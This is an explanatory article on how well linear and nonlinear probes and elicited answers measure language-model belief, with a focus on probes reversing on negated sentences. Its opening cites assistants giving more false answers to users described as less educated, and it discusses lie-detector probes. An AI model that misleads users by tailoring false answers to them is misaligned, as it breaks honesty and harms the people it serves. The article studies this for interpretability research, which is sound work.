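# How Probes and Elicited Answers Fail Basic Tests as Measures of Language-Model Belief

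## What it means to measure a model's belief, and the tests a measure should pass

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers to questions are sometimes false, often because the model lacks the relevant fact. In other cases, it seems to have the fact but output something else. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites assistants that gave more false answers when the prompt described a less educated user, a pattern that ignorance would not explain. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a *belief measurement*, which is any procedure that takes a model and a statement and returns a verdict or number meant to indicate whether, or how strongly, the model believes the statement.

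Researchers measure a model's beliefs in two main ways. They train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the model's internal activations, or they ask the model a question and read its answer. Both methods have done poorly on tests that look easy. For instance, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes with good scores on plain statements did little better than guessing, and often worse, on statements containing "not".

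Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) uses a fairly modest working notion of belief, in which the model internally marks a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and uses that mark to work out what to output. Whether the model also means or understands anything is a separate question.

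### From text to next-word probabilities

A model given the sentence "Paris is in France" first splits it into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from its current vector and those of the tokens before it. The vector at a given token and layer is called an *activation*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that researchers often probe, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

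After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Paris is in", a good model gives "France" a high probability and "banana" a tiny one. To generate text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats the computation. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in human-written text. Later they train it further to produce answers that people rate highly. Neither stage rewards truth as such, though Herrmann and Levinstein argue that tracking truth could well help a model do both tasks.

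Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at "Paris" can't depend on the word "France", because "France" comes later. If the model computes a judgement about the whole sentence, that judgement can appear only at the end of the sentence or after it, so researchers usually read the activation at the last token.

Marks and Tegmark tested this by giving LLaMA-2-13B two worked examples followed by the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and letting the model complete "This statement is:". They then swapped in single activations from a second run, identical except that "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", and measured how far each swap pushed the answer towards TRUE. Swaps mattered at the city name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark infer that the model stores its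 assessment of the statement at the last word and full stop. The largest model they tried, with 70 billion parameters, showed the pattern for cities but not for Spanish vocabulary. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to the custom because nothing guarantees that a signal which arises at the decisive word is still present at the full stop, and their own probe searches all the tokens.

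### Probes and elicited answers

To build a probe, a researcher collects statements with known truth values, runs each through the model, and saves the last-token activation at some chosen layer. The simplest and commonest design is the *linear probe*, which scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write theirs as

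p = σ(w · h), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where h is the activation minus the average activation over the training statements, w is the list of weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w until p comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, the *truth direction*, and the probe asks how far along it a statement lies. Suppose "Paris is in France." yields a weighted sum of 3. The probe then returns 0.95. If "Paris is in Australia." yields −2, it returns 0.12. At no point does the probe receive the words themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the exercise to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim they are contemplating.

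An *elicited answer* is what the model says or chooses when asked. One much-used version, P(True), comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which had models judge whether their own proposed answers were true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, apply it to statements. They show the model six solved examples, then the statement and the question whether it is true or false, and read off the probabilities of the two answer words:

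P(True) = P("true") / (P("true") + P("false")).

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.60 and "false" 0.15 after "Paris is in France", P(True) is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. A researcher can also ask the model to state a probability in figures, or offer it a bet. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that asking is enough, because a model can answer a question about its beliefs with the sort of reply its training favoured, without using any internal record of those beliefs.

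### Scoring a measurement

A probe can memorise the examples it was trained on, so researchers split their statements into a *training set*, which they use to fit the probe's weights, and a *test set*, which they hold back to evaluate it. Marks and Tegmark use 80% of the statements for training and 20% for testing. The simplest measure of performance is *accuracy*, the share of test statements the probe classifies correctly. When half the statements are true, random guessing is right 50% of the time on average.

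*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on the threshold for calling a statement true. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones 0.7 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies all four as true, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1 because both true statements score above both false ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUROC near 0 means the scores separate true from false almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, as Poulis and colleagues saw when they tested probes from early layers on negated sentences. AUROC measures only ranking, so even a perfect value does not show that a score of 0.8 means 80% confidence.

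A high score can still mislead if the test statements resemble the training statements too closely. In an example Levinstein and Herrmann borrow from image recognition, a classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand may learn to tell grass from sand, and so label a cow on a beach as a camel. Grass is a *proxy*, a property that coincides with the target in the training data but not elsewhere. The remedy is *out-of-distribution testing*, which uses material that differs in kind from the training set. For example, a probe trained on sentences about cities might be tested on Spanish vocabulary. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks such transfer above performance on familiar data and cites the negation failures as a reason.

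A probe can score poorly out of distribution for more than one reason. Researchers usually train a probe on ordinary statements and test it on altered ones, so a low score may reflect what the probe learned. Haller and colleagues instead train and test on statements altered in the same way. If true and false statements are still hard to separate, they attribute the problem to the model's representation.

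### The basic tests

A *basic test* makes a simple change to a statement or its setting, where the tester knows in advance whether and how a good measurement should change. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) took a similar approach in CheckList, a suite of behavioural tests presented in *Beyond Accuracy*. They argued that accuracy on held-out data often overestimates how good a language system is. Some CheckList tests make changes that should not affect the output, and others make changes that should alter it in a known way. The main tests for belief are listed below.

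| Change | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Paris is not in France." | The verdict flips |
| Conjunction | "Paris is in France and Rome is in Peru." | True only if both parts are |
| Paraphrase, typos, translation | "Pariss is in Frnace."; "Paris est en France." | No change |
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about penguins comes first | No change |
| Invented content | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." | No belief either way |
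| Related questions and choices | "Which currency do I need in Paris?" | Answers that fit the belief |

When a measurement returns probabilities, the logical tests become arithmetic. If a statement has probability p, its negation must have probability 1 − p. If two statements have probabilities p and q, the probability of their conjunction must be at most the smaller of the two and at least p + q − 1. The yes-or-no version of the conjunction test is reliable only for well-settled facts, because a model could coherently lean towards each of two statements and against their conjunction. For example, two independent statements with probability 0.7 each have a joint probability of 0.49.

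Context should change a belief only when it is relevant. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, use pairs such as the premise that four children are playing in water and the hypothesis that the children are wet. The premise should raise the probability of the hypothesis, and a premise that contradicts the hypothesis should lower it. An unrelated premise, or a string of random characters in its place, should have no effect.

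The Staakess sentence comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who made up both place names. They count a statement as neither true nor false for a model when the model's knowledge doesn't support either the statement or its negation strongly enough. A probe that can only answer "true" or "false" cannot express this. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because it may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate such cases. The negation test should therefore require confidence in one of two opposite sentences only when the model has some relevant knowledge.

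The test in the last row of the table covers more than the model's response to the statement itself. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) used consistency under paraphrase and entailment to judge whether stored information counted as belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, go further by testing *implanted beliefs*, claims that researchers have deliberately trained, edited or prompted a model to treat as true. One such claim is that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. A model that believed this should use 450 °F when writing code for a smart oven, take it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and maintain the claim when challenged. A model's choices can be tested in a similar way. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, note that three instructions are equivalent for a consistent decision-maker: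 act if the probability exceeds a third, treat a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, and take the bet at 2:1 odds. A model whose belief stays the same should therefore make the same decision under all three.

### Why these tests are reasonable

Formal theories of belief assign degrees of belief over an *algebra* of propositions, a set closed under negation and conjunction. If the set contains "Paris is in France" and "Proust was French", it also contains the denial of each and the claim that both are true. A measure that worked on a sentence but failed on its denial would not be measuring belief as these theories understand it. A measure should also give the same reading for paraphrases, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", because it is supposed to concern the state of the world that a sentence describes.

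There is also a practical argument for the logical tests, and it is probably the stronger one. Researchers hope to use these methods on statements whose truth they don't know, such as whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. But supervised training requires statements with reliable labels, and on those statements many other properties coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online", among others. Without labels, researchers can't check a method's accuracy, but they can still apply the logical tests. For example, no one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a method that labels both statements true with high confidence has made an error.

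People fail such tests too, so perfection is the wrong standard, and failures should be judged by how large and how systematic they are. Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence one of four criteria for a belief-like representation and treat it as a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives that view some support, because the probabilities it measured were rarely exactly coherent but usually needed only modest adjustment to become so. A probe can also pass a test without tracking truth. If it tracked "most people believe this" instead, it would still flip on nearly every negated sentence, as a truth probe should.

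### Truth, belief and presented truth

The statement "Paris is in France" is true, a capable model presumably believes it, and ordinary text presents it as true. A high score on such statements therefore doesn't show which of these three properties the measurement tracks.

Labels record whether a statement is true, not whether a model believes it, as Haller and colleagues say of their own. A map shows that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad observe that Bissau may never have appeared in a model's training data, in which case the model has no belief for the label to match. If the model holds a common misconception, a faithful measurement of belief should report it, and the accuracy score will count that report as a mistake. A measurement can also score well without reporting belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle gives stock tips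 that are reliably wrong. The forecaster does very well by reversing every tip, so the forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice but are not what he thinks. A probe trained on labels could use a model's internal states in the same way.

*Presented truth* is what the surrounding text asserts or takes for granted. Schouten and colleagues point out that when a premise precedes a hypothesis, a model might accept the premise because the text asserts it, or might rely on its own degree of belief in the premise. Negating the premise should make a model that accepts what the text asserts reverse or drop the support it gave the hypothesis. A model that relies on its own belief should give the hypothesis the same probability as before, so no measurement can satisfy both expectations.

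The text can also set up a game or a role. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction that had separated factual from non-factual answers ranked them in reverse after a few exchanges announcing "opposite day". They suspect that the direction had been tracking which answer was appropriate. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) have a model play Darwin and compare false claims that he would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. A measure of truth should rate both low, while a measure of what the role presents as true should rate the claims Darwin would have accepted higher.

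## Supervised probes tested on negated sentences

The debate over truth probes and negation began with a probe that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained to tell true sentences from false ones in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They found that it did better than guessing even on topics absent from its training data. Two months after their paper appeared, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann reported that when they rebuilt the probe for a larger model and tested it on sentences containing "not", it usually did worse than guessing.

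### Azaria and Mitchell's probe

Azaria and Mitchell expected such a probe to work because predicting what follows a sentence requires a model to represent whether the sentence is true. Text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to describe the claim as an old misconception, while text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. A model can still write a sentence that its later activations represent as false, because it writes one word at a time and can't revise earlier words. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural way to begin a sentence, since Pluto was once the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong.

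The researchers assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they filled in templates from tables. A true sentence paired an entry with one of its own properties ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one took the property from another randomly chosen row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. For example, the false version of "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" replaced "cloudy" with "clear". Two people checked these sentences, and the researchers dropped 48 that either of them questioned, which left 612. Few sentences in the whole dataset contained a negation.

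The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, ending in the same σ function that a linear probe uses. Unlike a linear probe, it can respond to combinations of the numbers in an activation, not only to their weighted sum. The activations came from OPT-6.7B, an open model from Facebook with 6.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, using each topic as the test in turn, and did this at five layers from the middle of the model to the end. Because they held back a whole topic, the probe could not succeed merely by learning what true sentences about a particular topic, such as cities, look like.

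The best layer for OPT-6.7B was the 20th, where accuracy averaged 71% and ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities and companies. For Llama-2-7B, the middle layer was best, with an average of 83%. The same network trained on activations from BERT, an older language model, averaged only 54%. Asking OPT-6.7B directly, after showing it a few solved examples, did no better. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, later repeated the work with 20 probes at each layer. Their averages at the best layers matched the originals to within 0.2 percentage points, so the result on ordinary sentences is reliable.

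A new topic changes what a sentence is about but not its grammar. Azaria and Mitchell tried a handful of extra sentences, two of which contained a negation. The probe gave "Jennifer Aniston is an actress" a score above 0.99, "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" 0.08, and "Humans don't need water" 0.03. Those scores are right, but both negated sentences are false, so a probe that rated every negated sentence as false would have done just as well.

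### Levinstein and Herrmann's negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell shared their code and data with Levinstein and Herrmann, who rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They added a seventh dataset, of 10,000 sentences about capitals. They read the activations at layers 52, 56 and 60 because they reasoned that a model would process a sentence's grammar and basic meaning before assessing its truth. They took the activations from the last word instead of the full stop, after finding that the choice made little difference.

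The rebuilt probes did well on ordinary sentences from a topic held out of training. They correctly classified 81% to 83% of the sentences about scientific facts and 72% to 77% of those about companies. They reached 97% on capitals, but that dataset overlaps heavily with the one on cities.

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the sentences in Scientific Facts and Companies to make two new test sets, NegFacts and NegCompanies. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its label changed from true to false. About half the sentences in each new set were true.

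They first trained probes for these sets using only the affirmative datasets on other topics, the arrangement that had given 81% to 83% on Scientific Facts. Later they trained the probes for NegFacts on the original Scientific Facts, the other six affirmative datasets and 550 labelled sentences from NegCompanies, so the training data included the relevant facts in affirmative form and many examples of negation on a different topic. For NegCompanies they swapped the roles of the two topics. The table gives the probes' accuracy at each layer, in per cent.

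| Test set | Training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Affirmative, other topics | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| NegFacts | Affirmative, other topics | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| NegFacts | All affirmative, plus NegCompanies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| NegCompanies | Affirmative, other topics | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
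| NegCompanies | All affirmative, plus NegFacts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

When the probes were trained only on affirmative sentences, five of the six results on negated sentences fell below 50%. The larger training set raised all six above 50%, but the best was only 63%.

Levinstein and Herrmann found the second set of results surprisingly poor, given how much the training data contained. But some of that data may have lowered the probe's accuracy. If a probe partly memorises that sentences about the earth orbiting the sun are labelled true, it will tend to label "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" true as well. A network of this size can memorise to some extent, since Azaria and Mitchell's network still fitted 62.5% of its training sentences when they assigned the labels at random. Training on the negated company sentences without the original facts would have helped to show whether memorisation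 was to blame.

### What accuracy below one half means

A probe that classifies 37% of a balanced set correctly does worse than chance, and reversing all its verdicts would make it 63% accurate. Its scores contain information about truth, but on these sentences they are inversely related to it.

Four negated sentences show how this can happen. Suppose three probes classify the affirmative originals perfectly. One tracks truth, one ignores the word "not", and one responds to sentences that are true and contain no negation. The last column shows one possible run of coin tosses.

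| Sentence | Correct verdict | Tracks truth | Ignores "not" | "True and contains no negation" | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earth doesn't orbit the sun. | False | False | True | False | True |
| Ice doesn't sink in water. | True | True | False | False | True |
| Tripoli isn't in Libya. | False | False | True | False | False |
| Rome isn't a country. | True | True | False | False | False |
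| Number right | | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The three probes are indistinguishable on the affirmative versions. On the negated versions, the probe that ignores "not" mislabels every sentence because it repeats the label it gave the original. The probe for "true and contains no negation" labels all four sentences false and so labels half of them correctly, the same score as the coin. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this probe from the coin, although the coin's labels are random and the probe's are completely predictable.

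Real probes also make mistakes on affirmative sentences. If a probe has accuracy a on the originals and ignores "not", it is right about a negated sentence exactly when it was wrong about the original, so its accuracy on the negated set is 1 − a. At layer 56, accuracy on Scientific Facts was 82%, so a probe that ignored "not" would score 18% on NegFacts. The actual figure was 37%, so the probe must have responded to the negation in some cases. For a rough estimate, suppose that adding "not" was equally likely to flip the probe's verdict whether that verdict was right or wrong. The fall from 82% to 37% then means that the probe flipped its verdict on about 30% of the sentences, whereas a probe that tracked truth would flip it on nearly all of them.

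### How much weight the numbers bear

Chance is unlikely to explain the worst results. Even if NegFacts included only 200 of the 612 sentences in its source pool, random guessing would score 37% or lower less than once in a thousand attempts. The NegCompanies results are less clear-cut. On 550 sentences, a guesser's score typically differs from 50% by about two percentage points, so 43% is well outside the usual range but 46% is close to its edge. At layer 60, the probe scored above 50% without training on negated sentences.

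Levinstein and Herrmann also gave the probes an advantage by training ten for each dataset and layer and keeping the most accurate, whereas Azaria and Mitchell reported the average of three. The ordinary scores of 81% to 83% are therefore probably somewhat higher than a typical probe would achieve. If Levinstein and Herrmann also selected the best of ten on the negated sets, a typical probe did even worse there than the table shows.

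Their choice of layers, by contrast, may have put the probes at a disadvantage. All three layers came from roughly the last eighth of the model, and other results suggest that truth is easier to read nearer the middle. In the reproduction by Servedio and colleagues, the average for Llama-2-7B fell from 83% at layer 16 to 73% at the last layer. Those figures are for affirmative sentences, so they don't show that a middle-layer probe would have handled negation. Later work gives some reason to think that it might, because the reversed rankings that Poulis and colleagues saw in early layers disappeared in the middle ones.

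The experiment also covered only one model (released in 2023), one kind of nonlinear probe, and two sets of negated sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the general conclusion that such probes fail on negation, and proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. Still, this one case is enough to show that a probe can be highly accurate on unfamiliar topics and systematically wrong on negated sentences.

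### Proxies that labelled data cannot rule out

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that their probes had probably learned a proxy for truth. Their list of eleven candidate proxies includes "true and contains no negation", "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community".

The list illustrates the problem but doesn't explain the results well. As the four-sentence example shows, a probe for "true and contains no negation" should score about 50% on negated sentences, which is too high to match the NegFacts results. A probe for "true and commonly believed" should do well on them, because most people believe that ice doesn't sink in water. A probe can score well below 50% only if it gives many negated sentences the label that was correct for the original sentence.

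A probe could produce this effect by detecting whether the things a sentence mentions normally go together. Servedio and colleagues complain that random swapping produced many trivially wrong sentences, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could classify many of these correctly by detecting odd combinations. Adding "doesn't" makes the zebra sentence true, but the combination is still odd. Azaria and Mitchell found a hint of something similar when they tested their probe on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B. Just under half were true, yet the probe classified about 70% as true, and they suggested that it might be accepting anything that seemed plausible. None of this proves that the LLaMA probes relied on plausibility. Later researchers looked for the cause of the reversal in the geometry of the activations.

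Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated sentences in the training data would probably produce better probes. Their deeper objection concerns the labels. No one, they argue, can confidently label sentences such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices." Contested claims about causes and motives, such as the claim that Caesar invaded Gaul out of ambition, have the same problem. The training set has to leave such sentences out, so its labels fail to rule out many proxies for truth.

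Even simple factual sentences can be hard to label as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the scientific facts include the statement that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. All three people who labelled the sentences written by OPT-6.7B marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. A probe learns to predict the labels, so if they follow common opinion where it is wrong, a probe for what is commonly believed will score higher than a probe for truth.

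To rule out a proxy for truth, a researcher needs labelled sentences on which the proxy and truth disagree. These are easy to find for some proxies. Negated truths separate "true" from "true and contains no negation", and surprising but well-established facts separate it from "true and commonly believed". Such sentences are much harder to find for other proxies. A sentence that separated "true" from "true and verifiable" would have to be true but unverifiable, so nobody could know how to label it. To separate truth from "accepted by the scientific community", the researcher would have to know of a case in which that community was mistaken.

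Levinstein and Herrmann's comparison with cows and camels helps to show why truth is an especially hard case. They credit the example to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which showed that a commercial image recogniser identified a cow in a pasture but missed cows on beaches. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It misidentified 19% of the animals at locations it had been trained on and 41% at new ones. The version with camels appears in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which proposes collecting training data from several settings where the link between animal and background varies in strength, and training the classifier to rely on features whose link to the label stays the same.

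That approach works for images only because people can recognise and label a cow in any setting. Researchers can similarly add negated sentences to a dataset, since whether "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" is true follows from a fact already in it. But they can't label sentences whose truth nobody can check, so a probe trained on a much more varied set of labelled sentences could still be tracking "true and verifiable" rather than just "true".

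## Why probes reverse on negation, and how far the repair reaches

The reversed probe results that Levinstein and Herrmann found have a geometric explanation. In many models, the activations of true and false sentences differ in two ways. One difference is the same for affirmative and negated sentences, while the other changes sign when the sentence contains "not". Training a probe only on affirmative sentences can't isolate either difference, because both separate true from false in that data. If the difference that changes sign is larger, the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones.

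The explanation suggests training probes on affirmative and negated sentences together. This repair works well for sentences negated with "not", but less well for sentences whose truth the model has to infer from several facts.

### Simple sentences and a simple probe

Marks and Tegmark supplied many of the sentences that later researchers used to study the problem. They wanted statements so simple that a model would very likely know whether they were true. The sentences in one dataset name the country a city is in, with one true and one false sentence for each city of more than 500,000 people. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, so a probe could not succeed by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Another dataset translates Spanish words into English, and two more compare numbers. Marks and Tegmark also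 made a negated copy of each sentence in the city and Spanish datasets.

Marks and Tegmark also proposed an unusually simple probe, whose direction is the average activation of the true sentences minus the average activation of the false ones. They argue that logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, can produce the wrong direction. If some other feature overlaps with truth in activation space, logistic regression tilts the probe's direction to reduce the interference. This improves the fit to the training data but moves the probe away from the direction along which the model represents truth.

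In the larger LLaMA-2 models, this *difference-of-means probe* classified sentences about as well as logistic regression. The two probes differed more in how strongly they could alter a model's judgements. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish sentences in LLaMA-2-13B and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled the false sentences true as confidently as it did true ones. For probes trained on city sentences and their negations, the effect was 0.85 with the difference of means and 0.33 with logistic regression.

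Marks and Tegmark then plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for city sentences and their negations, layer by layer. In early layers, the line from false to true pointed in opposite directions for the two sets. The two lines were at right angles further on, and pointed the same way in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like a close association between a city and a country, which adding "not" doesn't change.

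### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this pattern into a formula. They approximate the activation of a sentence as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for sentences of the same topic and polarity. The number τ is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a *general truth direction*, which points from false to true for both polarities. The vector t_P is a *polarity-sensitive truth direction*, which points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

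The reversal follows in a few steps. For affirmative sentences p is +1, so the true ones lie around μ + t_G + t_P and the false ones around μ − t_G − t_P. A difference-of-means probe trained on them therefore points along t_G + t_P. True negated sentences lie at t_G − t_P from their own average, so the probe gives them a score, relative to that average, of

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

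False negated sentences get the same score as true ones, but with the opposite sign. The cross terms cancel, so this result holds whatever the angle between the two directions. If t_P is longer than t_G, true negated sentences get negative scores and the probe ranks them below the false ones.

A made-up example with two-number activations shows the effect. Suppose that t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 2) and the averages are zero.

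| Sentence | Activation | Score along t_G + t_P | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia. (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe along t_G + t_P separates the affirmative sentences by a wide margin and gets both negated sentences wrong. With the lengths swapped, so that t_G is (2, 0) and t_P is (0, 1), the probe would score the true negated sentence 3 and the false one −3, classifying both correctly. Real activations scatter around these points, so if t_P is only slightly longer than t_G, the probe will do somewhat worse than chance on negated sentences instead of getting all of them wrong.

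Bürger and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA3-8B's layer 12 activations, using sentences on six topics in affirmative and negated form. They estimated both directions from five topics and classified the sentences of the sixth. The general direction was accurate on both affirmative and negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, was accurate on affirmative sentences but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones. They had fitted t_P to change sign with polarity, so a reversal on the training topics would have meant little, but it also appeared on topics excluded from the fit. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

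### The reversal across layers

Results from a single layer can mislead, as Poulis and colleagues found when they probed every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, then recovered in the middle layers. A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences would have no reason to prefer a middle layer to layer 4.

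Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation between true and false sentences lay along each direction. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of it and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

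These shares fit the derivation. As a simplified illustration, suppose that t_G and t_P are perpendicular and that each share is proportional to the squared length of its vector. The cosine of the angle between the affirmative and the negated truth direction is then

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

A cosine of −1 means the directions are opposite, 0 means they are at right angles, and 1 means they are the same. The shares at layer 7 give (0.10 − 0.38) / 0.48, or about −0.58, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should reverse on negated ones. The cosine is about 0 at layer 12 and positive by layer 16. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in their plots. The calculation is only rough, because Poulis and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression, and the two directions together covered only about half of the relevant variation at layer 7.

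Research on how models process "not" suggests why the early layers behave differently. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, information about "not" first moves to the word it negates. In the middle layers, attention, which carries information between tokens, then brings a combined representation of the two words to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", this representation favours words such as "solid". Before the model combines the words, its activations could reflect the association between Paris and France, but could hardly reflect a judgement on the negated claim. This evidence is indirect, because a model may process an unfinished sentence differently from a finished statement.

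The adjustment for "not" can also be too weak. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traces part of this weakness to attention heads that support the original answer. These heads attend less to that answer when the prompt contains a negation, but the reduction is sometimes too small. In six models, Zhou and colleagues similarly found that adding a negation nearly always shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but often not enough to make the right completion the preferred one. The models preferred the right completion for only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of affirmative ones. Switching off attention in the later layers raised the figure for negated prompts from 45% to 66% in Mistral-7B.

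### Truth and likely wording

The polarity-sensitive direction may represent association, but it could also represent how likely the wording is. LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though "France" makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark calculated how strongly the truth of a sentence correlates with the log probability that this model assigns to the sentence.

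| Sentences | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | −0.89 |

A probe that tracked likely wording would therefore look like an excellent truth probe on affirmative sentences but would tend to reverse on negated ones. Negated datasets test whether a probe can handle "not", and they also separate truth from likelihood, which ordinary true and false sentences confound.

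Marks and Tegmark trained probes for likelihood on text with no true or false labels. They generated passages with LLaMA-13B and ended each with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. The probes were accurate on some true/false datasets, including the affirmative Spanish sentences, but did worse than chance on others, especially where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated. A direction such as t_G, which is accurate on both affirmative and negated statements, must therefore carry information beyond likelihood, though it could still track what most people believe.

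Adding the likelihood probe's difference-of-means direction to false Spanish sentences in LLaMA-2-13B had an effect of 0.70 on the scale described above, not far below the 0.85 for a truth probe. Marks and Tegmark point to the 0.95 correlation between truth and likelihood on those sentences, but they leave open why the likelihood direction had such a large effect. Repeating the intervention on negated sentences, where the correlation is negative, would be more informative.

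Azaria and Mitchell expected models to represent truth because doing so helps them predict the text that follows. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, tested a concrete version of this idea, in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. They trained a one-layer model on artificial data with this property. The model first memorised individual facts, and separated true from false along a line only after much longer training. The toy model shows that this process is possible, and experiments with full-sized models gave some support to the idea that truth in context helps prediction.

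### Training on both polarities

The formula also shows how much negated material a probe needs. Suppose that a fraction q of the training sentences are negated and that half of the sentences of each polarity are true. The t_P terms then partly cancel in the averages, and a difference-of-means probe points along

t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P.

With no negated sentences, the result is the faulty direction t_G + t_P. When half the sentences are negated, t_P drops out, leaving only the general direction, t_G.

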